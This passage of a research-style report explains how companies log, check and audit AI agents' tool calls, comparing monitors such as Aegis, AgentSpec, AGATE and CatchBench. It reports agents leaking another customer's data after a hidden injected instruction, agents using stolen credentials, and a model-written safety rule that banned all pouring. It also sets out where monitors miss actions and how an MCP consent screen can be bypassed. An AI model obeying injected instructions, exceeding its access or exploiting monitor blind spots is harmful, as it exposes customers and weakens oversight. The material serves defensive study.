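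The answers about permission and execution have exceptions too. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so if someone steals the lookup agent's token, the thief's actions will appear in the database log under the lookup agent's name. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials in July, and in a log that recorded only the credential, their actions would have appeared under its owner's name. McGuinness's draft works with existing methods that require the presenter to prove that they hold a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

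A record of permission can also be wrong. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes an attack on an MCP server that uses one fixed identity with an outside service for all its clients. An employee approves access once, and the outside service stores that approval in the employee's browser. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the employee a link. If the employee clicks it, the outside service finds the earlier approval and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gains access as that employee. The outside service's records would show consent from the right person for the right server, although the employee never approved the attacker's client. To prevent this, the MCP server has to ask for consent for each client and record which ones the employee approved.

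### Why permissions must be recorded at the time

Suppose the complaint about the email reaches an investigator five months later. Employee-4417 had the right to read account notes on the day of the email, but has since moved to another department and no longer has it. An investigator who checks the current directory could wrongly conclude that the agent exceeded the employee's permissions. If the employee had instead gained permissions since, the investigator could wrongly conclude that the agent stayed within them.

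*Microsoft Entra audit log categories and activities* describes logs of changes to users and groups. An investigator could use these changes to reconstruct the directory's earlier state, but only if the company had kept every relevant one for five months. These logs also cover only the directory, while the meaning of "customers:read" depends on the database's own settings. If an administrator later excluded account notes from that scope, the name in the log would stay the same.

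Agents change faster than employees do. Microsoft identifies them by long numbers, and after someone deletes an agent, there may be no way to match its number to a name, an owner or a version. Entra Diff's *Agent ID* lists new lifecycle policies, still in preview, that monitor agents for inactivity and can take enforcement action. Removing unused agents is good security practice, but an agent that caused harm in May might no longer exist in October.

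Some tokens are opaque strings that can't be interpreted without the authorization server, which normally describes a token only while it is valid, so the service has to request the details when the call arrives and record them. Other tokens, like the decoded example above, contain the details themselves, but an attacker who obtained a log of working tokens could use them. The safest approach is to log the decoded fields and leave out the token. The log then lacks the issuer's signature, which would have let an outsider check the fields without trusting the company's log. A company that expects disputes could keep the signed tokens, which are harmless after they expire, in a restricted store with the public keys needed to verify them.

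In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues treat an agent's permissions and its identity as separate kinds of information. By that standard, a log entry for the customer lookup that named the employee and both agents but left out the scope would be incomplete.

Sometimes a user's name should not leave the company. Jones and colleagues advise putting as little personal information as possible in tokens and allow a pseudonym for the user. The delivery company, for example, doesn't need to know which employee asked about an order. Its log will then contain only the pseudonym, so the company that issued it has to keep a record linking the pseudonym to employee-4417 for as long as anyone might need to investigate.

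## Can a tool call be checked before it takes effect?

In the run where the delivery company's hidden instruction led to the disclosure, every token was genuine, so there were no grounds for the authorization server or the database to refuse the requests. An inline check can stop a call that an agent has permission to make, because it examines the call's content as well as the credential. But to stop the customer email, it would need a rule that distinguishes that email from the harmless ones the agent sends.

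### From request to decision

Agent software can pause before running a tool call while another program checks the request. A company that uses the Model Context Protocol has to add this check itself. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, which introduces a toolkit for adding one, points out that the protocol has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before it runs.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source program that checks tool calls before they take effect. Nian and colleagues' paper uses Aegis as its evidence that such checks are practical, but Yuan and Zhao also worked on that paper, so its endorsement isn't independent.

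When the model asks to send the customer email, code that Aegis adds to the agent software pauses the agent and passes the tool's name and arguments to a separate server. The server extracts all text from the arguments, including nested fields. If there is too much to examine, it treats the call as suspicious. It then compares the text with 22 patterns for things like database attacks, access to password files and personal data. Finally, it applies the company's own policies, such as one that lets an agent read a database but not change it.

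The server allows low- and medium-risk calls, blocks those that violate a policy, and holds other high-risk calls for a person to review. That person sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for the warning, and the agent can't do anything else in the meantime. Aegis records every decision in a signed hash chain, so it would have recorded the blocked first draft of the customer email, which was missing from the company's log.

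One of the paper's examples resembles the customer email. A support agent asks to send a message containing a social security number and a card number, and Aegis holds it for a person to review. Aegis counts three items of personal data in the call, including the recipient's email address. If an address alone were enough to trigger a hold, Aegis would hold every email. But a sentence about a customer's payment dispute contains no number or address for a pattern to match.

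### Rules for one call and for a sequence

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names the event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what the software should do if all of them hold. The software can stop the run, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or carry out a preset action. The two rules below are invented examples in this format. An exclamation mark means "not".

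```
rule @no_card_numbers
trigger send_email
check
  text_contains_card_number
enforce stop
end

rule @approve_after_reading
trigger external_send
check
  customer_data_read_in_this_run
  !this_message_approved
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The software can check the first rule using only the arguments of one call. To check the second, it needs a record of what happened earlier in the run. The table shows what it would store during the customer email run, assuming the company has approved the delivery service in advance to receive order numbers.

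| Step | Call or event | Stored beforehand | Decision and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the customer's record | Nothing | Allow; store that the run has read customer data |
| 3 | The agent queries the delivery company's service | Customer data read | Allow, because of the advance approval |
| 5 | The agent tries to send the first draft | Customer data read; no approval of this text | Hold; the employee refuses |
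| 7 | The employee approves the revised draft | Customer data read | Store a hash of the recipient and text |
| 8 | The agent sends the revised draft | Customer data read; approval of this text | Allow; mark the approval as used |

Without the advance approval, the rule would also have held the query in step 3, since that sends data outside the company too.

The stored information has to be tied to the run. If a lookup agent reads the record and a support agent sends the email, the rule works only if both calls carry the same run identifier. If the company spreads its calls over several gateways, those gateways need a shared store. If the agent saves customer data to its memory, the label has to be saved with it, or the next run will start without that label.

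In the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues publish, the decision depends only on the tool's name and arguments, which is enough for the first rule but not the second. AgentSpec's conditions can refer to the whole run so far. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that applies 170 rules to single calls and also looks for seven harmful sequences. *AgentTrust* acknowledges that the available tests judge each action separately and can't measure what the sequence rules add, so there is much less evidence for sequence rules than for rules on single calls.

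The second rule can also require too many approvals. A customer-service agent reads customer data in almost every run, so an employee would have to approve almost every email it sends. If the agent sends 400 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, that is more than three hours of work a day.

### What the tests of fixed rules show

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested it on. They took the attacks from published lists and earlier tests of agent security, which describe the same kinds of technique as Aegis's patterns. The result shows that the patterns work as intended, but we can't estimate from it how many real attacks Aegis would miss. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a system that missed 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking them all.

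Only two of the 48 attacks involved sending data out of the company. Eleven were database attacks and eleven were attempts to manipulate the model through text. None tested the patterns for leaked personal data, which are the most relevant ones for the customer email. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports a much worse result for a different pattern filter on a different test. That filter is a lightweight early stage of a longer check, and on its own it caught about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts.

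Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A run of 50 calls would take less than half a second longer, while a single model response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Yuan and colleagues measured this on a local deployment, so a gateway in another data centre would be slower.

#### False alarms

Aegis also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. This sounds low, but it means 1,200 false alarms in 100,000 harmless calls. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless run of 50 calls would be

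1 − 0.988^50 ≈ 0.45

or 45%. For a run of ten calls, like the one behind the customer email, it would be about 11%. Six errors are also too few for a precise rate. The true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%, which would put the chance for the 50-call run between about 20% and 73%.

However, all six errors had the same cause. They were ordinary database queries that resembled a known attack because they contained an "or", such as a search for orders that are late or lost. An agent that writes many such queries might be interrupted in almost every run, while one that never writes its own queries might have no false alarms. A company can exempt a particular tool from the pattern, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, but a tool that runs database queries is the one that most needs protection from database attacks.

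#### AgentSpec's results

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused some and planned 422 programs, of which AgentSpec's rules flagged 333, or 79%. They claim a rate of over 90%. The rate does rise to 91% if one leaves out two categories, with 58 programs in total, in which the agent had not done the risky thing it was asked to do.

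The researchers examined the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 to be harmless. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it provides no false-alarm rate for normal work. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, which makes the test easier than protecting an agent from a risk that nobody has described.

A second test, on a simulated household robot, did include safe tasks. With AgentSpec, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. This drop seems acceptable if it prevents hazards such as pouring water on a laptop. Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for code and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot.

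Writing good rules takes effort, so the researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them. Its rules flagged 87% of the risky programs. But when the researchers asked for a rule against unsafe pouring of liquids, the model banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. A company that asked a model for a rule against disclosing customer data could easily get one that bans email.

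### Using a language model for selected calls

Fixed rules are fast, but they can't judge whether an email reveals too much. A language model could compare the email with the employee's instruction and the customer's record, but checking every tool call this way is slow and expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses fixed rules to choose which calls the model examines.

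Some of their rules match a single action, such as a particular kind of shell command, and others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context followed by an outbound transfer. When a pending action matches a rule, a second language model receives the task, the recent records of the run and a description of the rule, then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system blocks the action and terminates the agent after one malicious label or three suspicious ones.

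The rules are not written by hand. A language model receives examples of missed attacks and false alarms, then proposes new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The system keeps a revision only if it improves this score:

score = share of harmful runs flagged − share of harmless runs flagged − 0.1 × (tokens used ÷ tokens used at the start)

In the last round of tuning, the system flagged 95% of harmful runs and 7.5% of harmless ones, for a score of 0.829. It used 15,700 tokens per run instead of 34,300. The scoring formula gives the detection rate and the false alarm rate equal weight, which is reasonable when half the runs are harmful, as in the tuning data. With one harmful run in 10,000, as in the SIEM example, a company would need to give false alarms much more weight.

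The table shows the results on 149 new runs, of which 81 were harmful.

| What the language model examines | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the initial rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

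The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action and caused half as many false alarms, but it missed more than a quarter of the harmful runs. On a separate validation set, it flagged 24.2% of harmless runs, so the 5.9% false-alarm rate may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also used only runs that two separate judges both labelled harmful or both labelled safe, which probably removed the hardest cases.

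The detection rate also depends on how one counts refusals. The company that provides the auditing model sometimes refused to process a request because the run contained harmful content, much as commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse its logs. Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each refusal as a detection. Of the 59 harmful runs the system flagged, 14 were flagged only because of a refusal. Without those 14, the rate could be as low as 55.6%.

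The paper doesn't report the delay in seconds because the researchers replayed recorded runs. Yuan and colleagues say a model takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. If each audit took that long, the 2.33 audits would add about 2 to 70 seconds to a run. That is much slower than Aegis but may be acceptable for an email.

The tuned system missed ten harmful runs that the model flagged when it examined every action. In five of them, the rules had not selected the decisive action. Two of these five involved web browser clicks that the log recorded only by element number, so no rule could detect what the agent had clicked. A missing field can therefore defeat an inline check as well as an investigation.

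### Tracking where data came from

A sequence rule treats every email after a customer lookup the same way, while a data-flow rule applies only if the email contains information from the lookup. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into an internet address record. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's access key, and an outsider can read the record.

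AGATE stores hashes of short pieces of text from the files, web pages and tool results that the agent reads, along with each piece's source. When the agent tries to send something out, AGATE looks for the same pieces in the tool call's arguments. A company could use this method to catch an agent that mistakenly opens Customer A's record while writing to Customer B. If a line in the email matches Customer A's record, a rule could block the email because it is addressed to Customer B.

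AGATE also checks who authorised the call. An approval covers one tool with the exact arguments the person approved, expires after a set time and allows a limited number of uses. If the agent later changes an argument, such as the recipient, it has to ask again. AGATE accepts approvals only from the agent software's own approval function, so text in a document such as "the manager has approved this" does not count as approval.

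The main drawback is false alarms. AGATE denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Eleven scenarios are too few for a reliable rate, but false alarms occur because copying text from one place to another is often the whole task. The method is also less reliable when an agent rephrases information, as it normally does in an email. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues identify both problems as limits of their approach. A stricter match would cause fewer false alarms but miss more of the rephrased text.

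Other systems check calls against the agent's plan instead of matching text. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes one that makes a plan from the user's instruction and the list of tools before the agent reads anything else, so the delivery company's hidden instruction would arrive too late to change it. Ordinary code compares each call with the plan, and a language model examines only the calls that don't fit. If the plan did not include reading account notes, the check would flag that lookup. But if the agent needed the notes to answer the customer, the plan would allow both the lookup and the email, without specifying which sentences belonged in the message.

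A monitor can also compare a run with earlier ones. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Agent-Sentry that does this and uses a language model only for ambiguous cases. It reportedly stopped 94.3% of successful attacks through hidden instructions in two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of harmless executions.

| System | Harmless work in the test | How much of it the system interrupted |
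|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 500 tool calls | 1.2% of calls |
| Two-stage auditor, test data | 68 runs | 5.9% of runs |
| Two-stage auditor, validation data | 33 runs | 24.2% of runs |
| Agent-Sentry | Harmless executions in two benchmarks | 4.9% of executions |
| AGATE | 11 file-processing scenarios | 6 scenarios with at least one denial |

These rates are not directly comparable. Aegis's is the lowest, but it applies to single calls. If its errors were independent, Aegis would interrupt about 11% of ten-call runs, more than the two-stage auditor did on its test data. A buyer comparing such products should ask for the rate per run, measured on runs like the buyer's own.

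### Harm in permitted steps and unchecked actions

Some harm, such as the hiring agent's bias, doesn't appear in any single call, so an inline check could not prevent it by blocking one call.

Totals are easier to control, because a rule can keep a running count and refuse further calls above a limit. AGATE's advance permissions can limit both the number of uses and the total amount. As with the database rate limit, the count has to cover all of the company's agents together.

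A check, like a wrapper or a gateway, misses actions that don't pass through it, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Aegis. For example, the check may examine the command that starts a script but not what the script does next. *AgentBouncer* (2026) addresses this by checking the system calls and network requests a tool makes while it runs. If it refuses one, the tool receives an ordinary permission error, and the agent gets an explanation afterwards. This approach suits coding agents, but it works only on machines where the company has installed AgentBouncer.

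### Approval by a person

When a rule is uncertain, holding a call for a person to review does not always prevent a disclosure. In the original run, an employee approved the customer email even though it contained information it should not have disclosed. The employee could read the text but may not have known that a line came from another customer's record. Aegis's approval screen might not have helped, because it shows the call's arguments but not the source of each sentence. An approval request for an email should therefore also name the records the agent read and highlight any text that matches them.

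Approvals also become less useful as their number grows. At one minute each, Aegis's 1,200 false alarms per 100,000 harmless calls would take 20 hours to review. People who have approved hundreds of harmless requests will probably start to approve them without reading, and a harmful request will look much like the others. The company can reduce the number of requests by asking only about irreversible actions and using fixed rules for everything else.

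Someone also has to be available to answer approval requests. Aegis checks for an answer every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. If an agent works overnight, the company has to decide in advance whether an unanswered request counts as a refusal. Treating it as consent would defeat the purpose of requiring approval, but treating it as a refusal means some jobs will be unfinished in the morning.

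### When the checker fails

The company faces the same choice when the checking software breaks down. It can let calls through unchecked or block them, which stops all its agents. A checker that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year.

The two-stage auditor provides a little evidence for blocking. The model provider refused to audit 15 of the test runs, and 14 of them were harmful, so stopping those runs was nearly always right. But the provider refused because of the runs' content. A network failure affects harmless and harmful runs alike, so blocking during an outage would mostly stop harmless work.

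A company can decide separately for each kind of action whether to allow it while the checker is down. The customer-service agent might continue to look up orders and save drafts, but its emails would wait, because a delayed email about a late order does little harm and a disclosure can't be reversed. If the agent read customer data during the outage, the checker has no record of it, and its sequence rules would allow the next email without approval. When the checker starts working again, it should therefore treat every run still in progress as having read customer data.

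## Does a finished log reveal more than a run in progress?

An inline check can use only what the agent has done so far, while a later reviewer can read the whole run, including how it ended. The reviewer should do better, but few researchers have measured by how much. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this question. It tests auditing methods on the agent's configuration alone before a run, on the growing trace during the run, and on the complete trace afterwards. Zhao is also one of Nian's co-authors on *Auditable Agents*, so the two papers aren't independent.

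### Seven tasks at three stages

CatchBench scores 72 methods, from simple rules to eleven language models, on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The runs come from three public collections: 376 by coding agents (SWE-Gym), 660 by customer-service agents for an airline and a shop (tau-bench), and 126 failed runs by groups of agents (Who&When). Two of the seven tasks each use two collections, so the table has nine rows.

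| Stage | Task | Measure | Trivial rule or guessing | Range of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Find permissions the agent doesn't need | F1 | 0.601 | 0.020–0.695 |
| During | Predict failure, coding | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.534–0.818 |
| During | Predict failure, customer service | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.541–0.645 |
| During | Notice a planted use of outdated data | Share caught at 5% false alarms | 0.024 | 0.061–0.122 |
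| After | Find the faulty step | Share of first choices correct | 0.119 | 0.048–0.452 |
| After | Detect failure, coding | ROC-AUC | 0.483 | 0.319–0.850 |
| After | Detect failure, customer service | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.490–0.665 |
| After | Find a planted fault | Share of first choices correct | 0.032 | 0.000–0.309 |
| After | Name the kind of planted fault | ROC-AUC | 0.498 | 0.566–0.675 |

F1 combines the share of flagged permissions that are unnecessary with the share of unnecessary permissions that the method flags. ROC-AUC is the chance that a method rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

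Only the rows on predicting failure can be compared with one another, because Zhao and colleagues gave the same methods the first 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% (the finished trace) of the same traces. In the other rows, the labels, measures and methods change from task to task. The next table shows the ROC-AUC for predicting failure of a model that uses all the available features of a run, and of one that uses only the run's size.

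| Share of the trace | Coding, all features | Coding, size only | Customer service, all features | Customer service, size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.808 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.621 |
| 50% | 0.810 | 0.813 | 0.628 | 0.612 |
| 75% | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.643 | 0.633 |
| 100% | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.665 | 0.629 |

With all features, using the finished trace instead of only its first quarter improves the score by just 0.006 for coding and 0.030 for customer service. A live monitor therefore seems to lose almost nothing by not waiting for the run to finish.

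However, the coding agents' failed runs were shorter than their successful ones. A quarter of a short run is also shorter than a quarter of a long one, so the size of the extract indicates how long the full run will be, which a live monitor wouldn't know. Zhao and colleagues warn that a good result at 25% doesn't amount to a working alarm, and the size-only model's score of 0.794 suggests that most of the apparent ability to predict failure early comes from this clue. Size is less informative in the customer-service runs, where no method reached 0.70, the researchers' threshold for a useful warning, even with the finished trace. These methods mostly count steps and follow the links between them. A method that could interpret the text of an email might gain more from seeing how the run ended.

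### Problems in the benchmark's own data

Zhao and colleagues say that their three sharpest results point to weaknesses in their own data. One concerns the configurations from one of the six sources, where the list of tools always began with the tool the task needed. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest found all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms, although it used neither their names nor their permissions. A method could therefore score well on that source without assessing permissions.

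The researchers planted faults by altering real runs so that a step used outdated data or lacked a source it depended on. They had set five conditions that planted-fault data must meet to count as evidence. One version of the data failed because the alteration left a mark that a trivial check could detect perfectly. For the other version, three conditions remain undecided, and no human has yet confirmed that the faults are realistic. The three table rows with planted faults therefore show how the methods behave, but aren't evidence of how well they would work on real failures.

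The last problem is that the measured benefit of knowing which steps depend on which can vary with how run size is modeled. For the coding runs, adding this information to a straight-line model of run size raised the ROC-AUC by 0.147. When the size model could fit a curve instead, the gain became −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the customer service runs, the gain was about 0.045 with either model.

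The last two results are reasons for caution about Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults, in which links between inputs and outputs were the most valuable thing to record. There is little evidence yet that such links help software detect ordinary failures, though an investigator can still use them.

### How early a warning can come

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor trained only on successful runs. At each step it summarises the agent's text, the model's confidence in its words, and details of the action such as the tool, the delay and any error. It predicts the next step and adds up its prediction errors, so a series of slightly odd steps can trigger an alarm even if no single step would. Scoring a step takes well under a millisecond. Leaving out the confidence data made almost no difference, so a company could use the method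 with a model provider that doesn't reveal it.

In sample traces with four kinds of planted fault, the alarm came one step after the fault. But the monitor generally needs several steps to gather evidence, and many failed runs end before then. In a collection of 771 failed runs from another research group, 61% ended within three steps of the error, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 6.9% went on for at least nine steps, and it caught about half of those. Overall, it detected 4.8% of the failures.

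On Dubey's own test runs, the monitor caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 successful runs (17%). A monitor that Dubey moved from one model to another without retraining flagged 75% of the healthy runs. A company that changes models would therefore have to collect new examples of normal behaviour to retrain the monitor first.

Ordinary checks did much better. One recalculated the total in the agent's answer from its tools' results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures on the same runs and 93% on 120 later runs, with no false alarms in either set. They can do this partly because they happen at the end of the run, after the agent has produced its answer but before anyone receives it.

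Dubey also tested whether intervening helped. The software returned 55 wrong runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Without a hint, the second attempt corrected 16% of them. When the software also told the agent which check had failed, 45% were corrected, and the success rate over all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. More detailed hints, which included the finding and its values and often the correct total, worked no better.

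This is the best evidence in these studies that a warning can improve the outcome, but it comes from a single-author preprint and depends on the ordinary checks rather than the behavioural monitor. In a smaller test of 25 live runs with planted faults, the monitor's alarms led to successful retries only when the agent had drifted from its goal. When a tool was broken, retrying gave the same bad result. Going back also works only while the agent's actions can be undone, so it could correct a draft of the customer email but not a sent one.

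*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained on both failed and successful runs. It reads a record of each step's action and result and estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. When set to flag about 10% of successful runs, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. In one failed run of 20 steps, it gave its first warning at step 13. Four older methods usually gave their warnings just before the end.

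A 10% false-alarm rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day at the 10,000 daily runs in the SIEM example. Huang and colleagues did not test whether stopping or correcting the flagged runs would have improved the results, or how the monitor performs on unfamiliar tasks and agents.

Both early-warning studies need records of finished runs to train their monitors. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) also uses retrospective analysis to mark the first serious error that the agent never corrected, so that its monitor can learn how runs look before and after that point. A company that never examines old runs would not have these marked examples for training.

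### Finding the faulty step in a complete trace

Knowing that a run failed is easier than knowing why. Researchers usually try to identify the decisive step, the earliest step at which a correction would have turned the failure into a success. They also try to identify which agent took it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that identifying the agent is easier, because an agent may act many times in a run and a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

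The Who&When collection comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which tested whether language models could identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. According to Dubey, the study's accuracy figures were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Models identified the step more reliably when they read the run a piece at a time. The study's explanation was that they have difficulty finding details in long texts.

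Newer models do better. The table shows how often several methods ranked the right step first in CatchBench, and how often they ranked it in their top three.

| Method | First choice correct | Among the first three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 75.4% |
| Best method without a language model | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Guessing | 11.9% | 34.6% |

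In a later addition, Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored between 47.6% and 50.0%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores because CatchBench uses only 126 of the 184 Who&When runs. The differences between the best models are also too small to rank them on so few runs.

The 126 runs have 1,099 steps in total, an average of fewer than nine each. A person could read one in a few minutes, yet even the best models of 2026 miss the decisive step in about half of them. The models are also a little inconsistent. Claude Opus 5 got the same score on both attempts but named a different step in 9 of the 126 runs.

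To limit the length of what the models read, Zhao and colleagues cut each step off at 1,500 characters, which removed text from 268 steps in 108 of the runs. Some errors may have been in the missing text, so complete records might raise the scores. But three-quarters of the steps were intact, and somebody would still have to interpret a complete log. The investigators who used language models on OpenAI's transcripts had the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

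CatchBench also tested ten of the models on reading the same runs step by step and saying when the decisive mistake had occurred. The seven strongest did 1.6 to 11.1 percentage points better with the whole trace, while the three weakest did worse. This reverses the 2025 finding, at least for strong models, and is modest evidence that later steps help explain earlier ones. However, the step-by-step version truncated the text more, which makes the comparison less clean, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

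Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, appear to contradict it. They trained a small language model to read a run as it unfolds and raise an alarm at the decisive error. On their own data, it wrongly stopped 2.4% of successful runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On Who&When, it reportedly named the right step 57.7% of the time, more than any model that read the finished traces in CatchBench. But 57.7% matches 15 correct answers out of 26, while GPT-4.1's score matches 16 out of 42 and Gemini 3 Flash's matches 14 out of 43. Each score probably covers only the runs in which the model raised an alarm, and 15 correct answers over 43 runs would be 35%.

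#### How well people do

People's accuracy is harder to measure because researchers score the models against people's judgements. Agreement between people gives some idea of it. Zhao and colleagues cite a different benchmark, AgentProcessBench, whose annotators agreed 89.1% of the time when they marked individual steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. Choosing the single decisive step is probably harder, because a run can contain several bad steps and nobody can be sure what would have happened without any one of them.

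Some researchers have therefore made the test less strict. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also counts an answer as correct if it is within a few steps of the marked one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines several annotations and also scores the model's explanation and the action it says the agent should have taken. These measures are more useful to a company investigating a complaint, because an investigator can read three suspicious steps almost as easily as one, but a correct step number with a wrong explanation could lead the company to fix the wrong thing.

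### Waiting for evidence or acting in time

An agent can fail without producing an error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. The effects of some attacks may also take many steps to appear.

Suppose customers can email the company's agent to change the contact address on their account. Of 10,000 such requests, 10 come from impostors. The change looks the same in every case. Later in the run, 2% of the honest customers and 9 of the 10 impostors also ask for the account's full history. Of those who ask, a tenth of the honest customers and all 9 impostors want it sent to the new address.

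| Point in the run | Runs that reach it | Impostors among them | What the company can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the address | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | The whole disclosure |
| The agent retrieves the full history | 209 | 9 (4.3%) | The whole disclosure |
| The agent asks to send it to the new address | 29 | 9 (31%) | The whole disclosure, if a check holds the email |
| The real customers complain | Perhaps 9 | Nearly all | Later disclosures to the same impostors |

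If the company reviewed every change of address, it would need 10,000 reviews to find 10 impostors. If it waited until the agent asked to send the history, it would need only 29 reviews to find 9 of them. Waiting longer would make the company more certain, but the agent would already have sent the data. So the best time to decide is just before the first action that the company can't reverse.

The balance is different when every step does some harm. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes early warning as a repeated choice between raising the alarm now and waiting for more evidence. It suggests that early intervention may be preferable in a safety-critical system, while avoiding false alarms may matter more in a busy support service. The agent in the SIEM example, which copied one customer record after another, is closer to the safety-critical case.

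The finished log has a clear advantage if the impostor spreads the attack across separate runs. Suppose the impostor changes the address on Monday and asks for the history in a new email on Thursday. Each request starts its own run, and each run looks ordinary. A check limited to the current run would let both through, but a reviewer who searched a week of logs for recently changed addresses could connect them. The company could then add the date of the last address change to the information its inline check uses.

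### Failed tasks and security breaches

Most of these studies measure whether an agent completed its task. SWE-Gym and tau-bench label a run by its outcome, and *AgentForesight* calls a run "safe" if it succeeded without a decisive error, whether or not the agent disclosed anything. By that standard, the run that produced the customer email might count as safe, because the agent wrote to the customer about the late order as the employee had asked.

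Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs by shop agents against five rules, one of which requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. In five of those 21, the shop's software accepted every action. A monitor trained to predict task failure would have had no basis for flagging any of the 21.

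Dubey also tried the behavioural monitor on ATBench, a collection of runs labelled as safe or unsafe in the ordinary sense. It detected 31% of the unsafe runs. The rate was 51% when the agent had used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% when the problem was inaccurate information. The monitor is much better at detecting unusual actions than at assessing what a message says, so it would probably have missed the customer email.
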